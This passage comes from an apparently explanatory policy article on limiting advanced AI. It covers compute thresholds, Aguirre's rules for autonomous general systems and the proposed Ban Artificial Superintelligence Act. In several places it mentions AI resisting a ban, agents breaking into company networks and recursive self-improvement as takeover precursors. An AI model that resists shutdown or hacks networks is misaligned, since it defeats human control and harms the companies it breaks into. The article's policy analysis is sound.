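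The limit on training is only about twice the computing power xAI used for Grok 4. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs would have reached it about five months after Grok 4's run. The limit on running AI is looser than it looks, because it would allow a million copies of a human-level AI to run at once if each needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, as Karnofsky assumes. If the law treated each copy as a separate system, it would not limit the number of copies at all.

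Computation is also a poor guide to ability over time, because better methods get more out of each chip. A fixed limit would permit stronger AI every year unless governments kept lowering it. A METR member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity for this reason, since efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. Perplexity reflects these gains when they occur in pretraining. But outsiders can verify computation much more easily, so using both measures might work better than using either alone.

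Aguirre also wants stricter rules for systems that fall below the computation limits but combine his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence). The developer of such a system would face strict liability and would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training began. Before using the system, the developer would have to show that the risk of major harm was below a level the authority had set, and that people could control the system and switch it off.

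This approach fits the evidence about combinations better than a single number does, but it is harder to apply. A company might sell a general and intelligent model that only answers questions, and a customer could make it autonomous with a short program that lets it act repeatedly on its own answers. The regulator would have to decide whether to judge the model as sold or as customers were likely to use it. Judging it as sold would leave a large gap in the rules, because customers could make exempt models autonomous. But if the regulator considered likely use, most of today's leading models would fall under the strictest rules.

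### Banning the precursors

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, raises the same problem more sharply. The bill has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and systems with traits that the bill lists as precursors to it. An article in the magazine Reason argues that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

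There is good reason for a ban to include precursors, because a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only when the system could already resist it. But a trait that appears early enough to serve as a warning will usually appear in many harmless systems too. Suppose one system in 1,000 is on its way to becoming dangerous, and that system and 5 per cent of the others have a precursor trait. The ban would cover about 50 harmless systems for each dangerous one. If the ban applied only to systems with several such traits, it would cover fewer harmless ones, but a developer could more easily avoid it by leaving one trait out.

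The bill's threshold could therefore be right even if, as critics claim, it would cover today's AI. Today's leading agents have some of the abilities a takeover would require, such as working for days without supervision and breaking into other companies' networks. Someone who thinks the remaining obstacles could disappear within a year or two might want the law to cover these agents now, while those who expect robots and self-sufficiency to take decades would think the bill bans useful products and adds little safety.

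In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. It would target the one precursor that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also all track, but lawmakers would still have to define it. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and did none of it fully autonomously. A ban could already apply to that work, but only if it included research supervised by humans.
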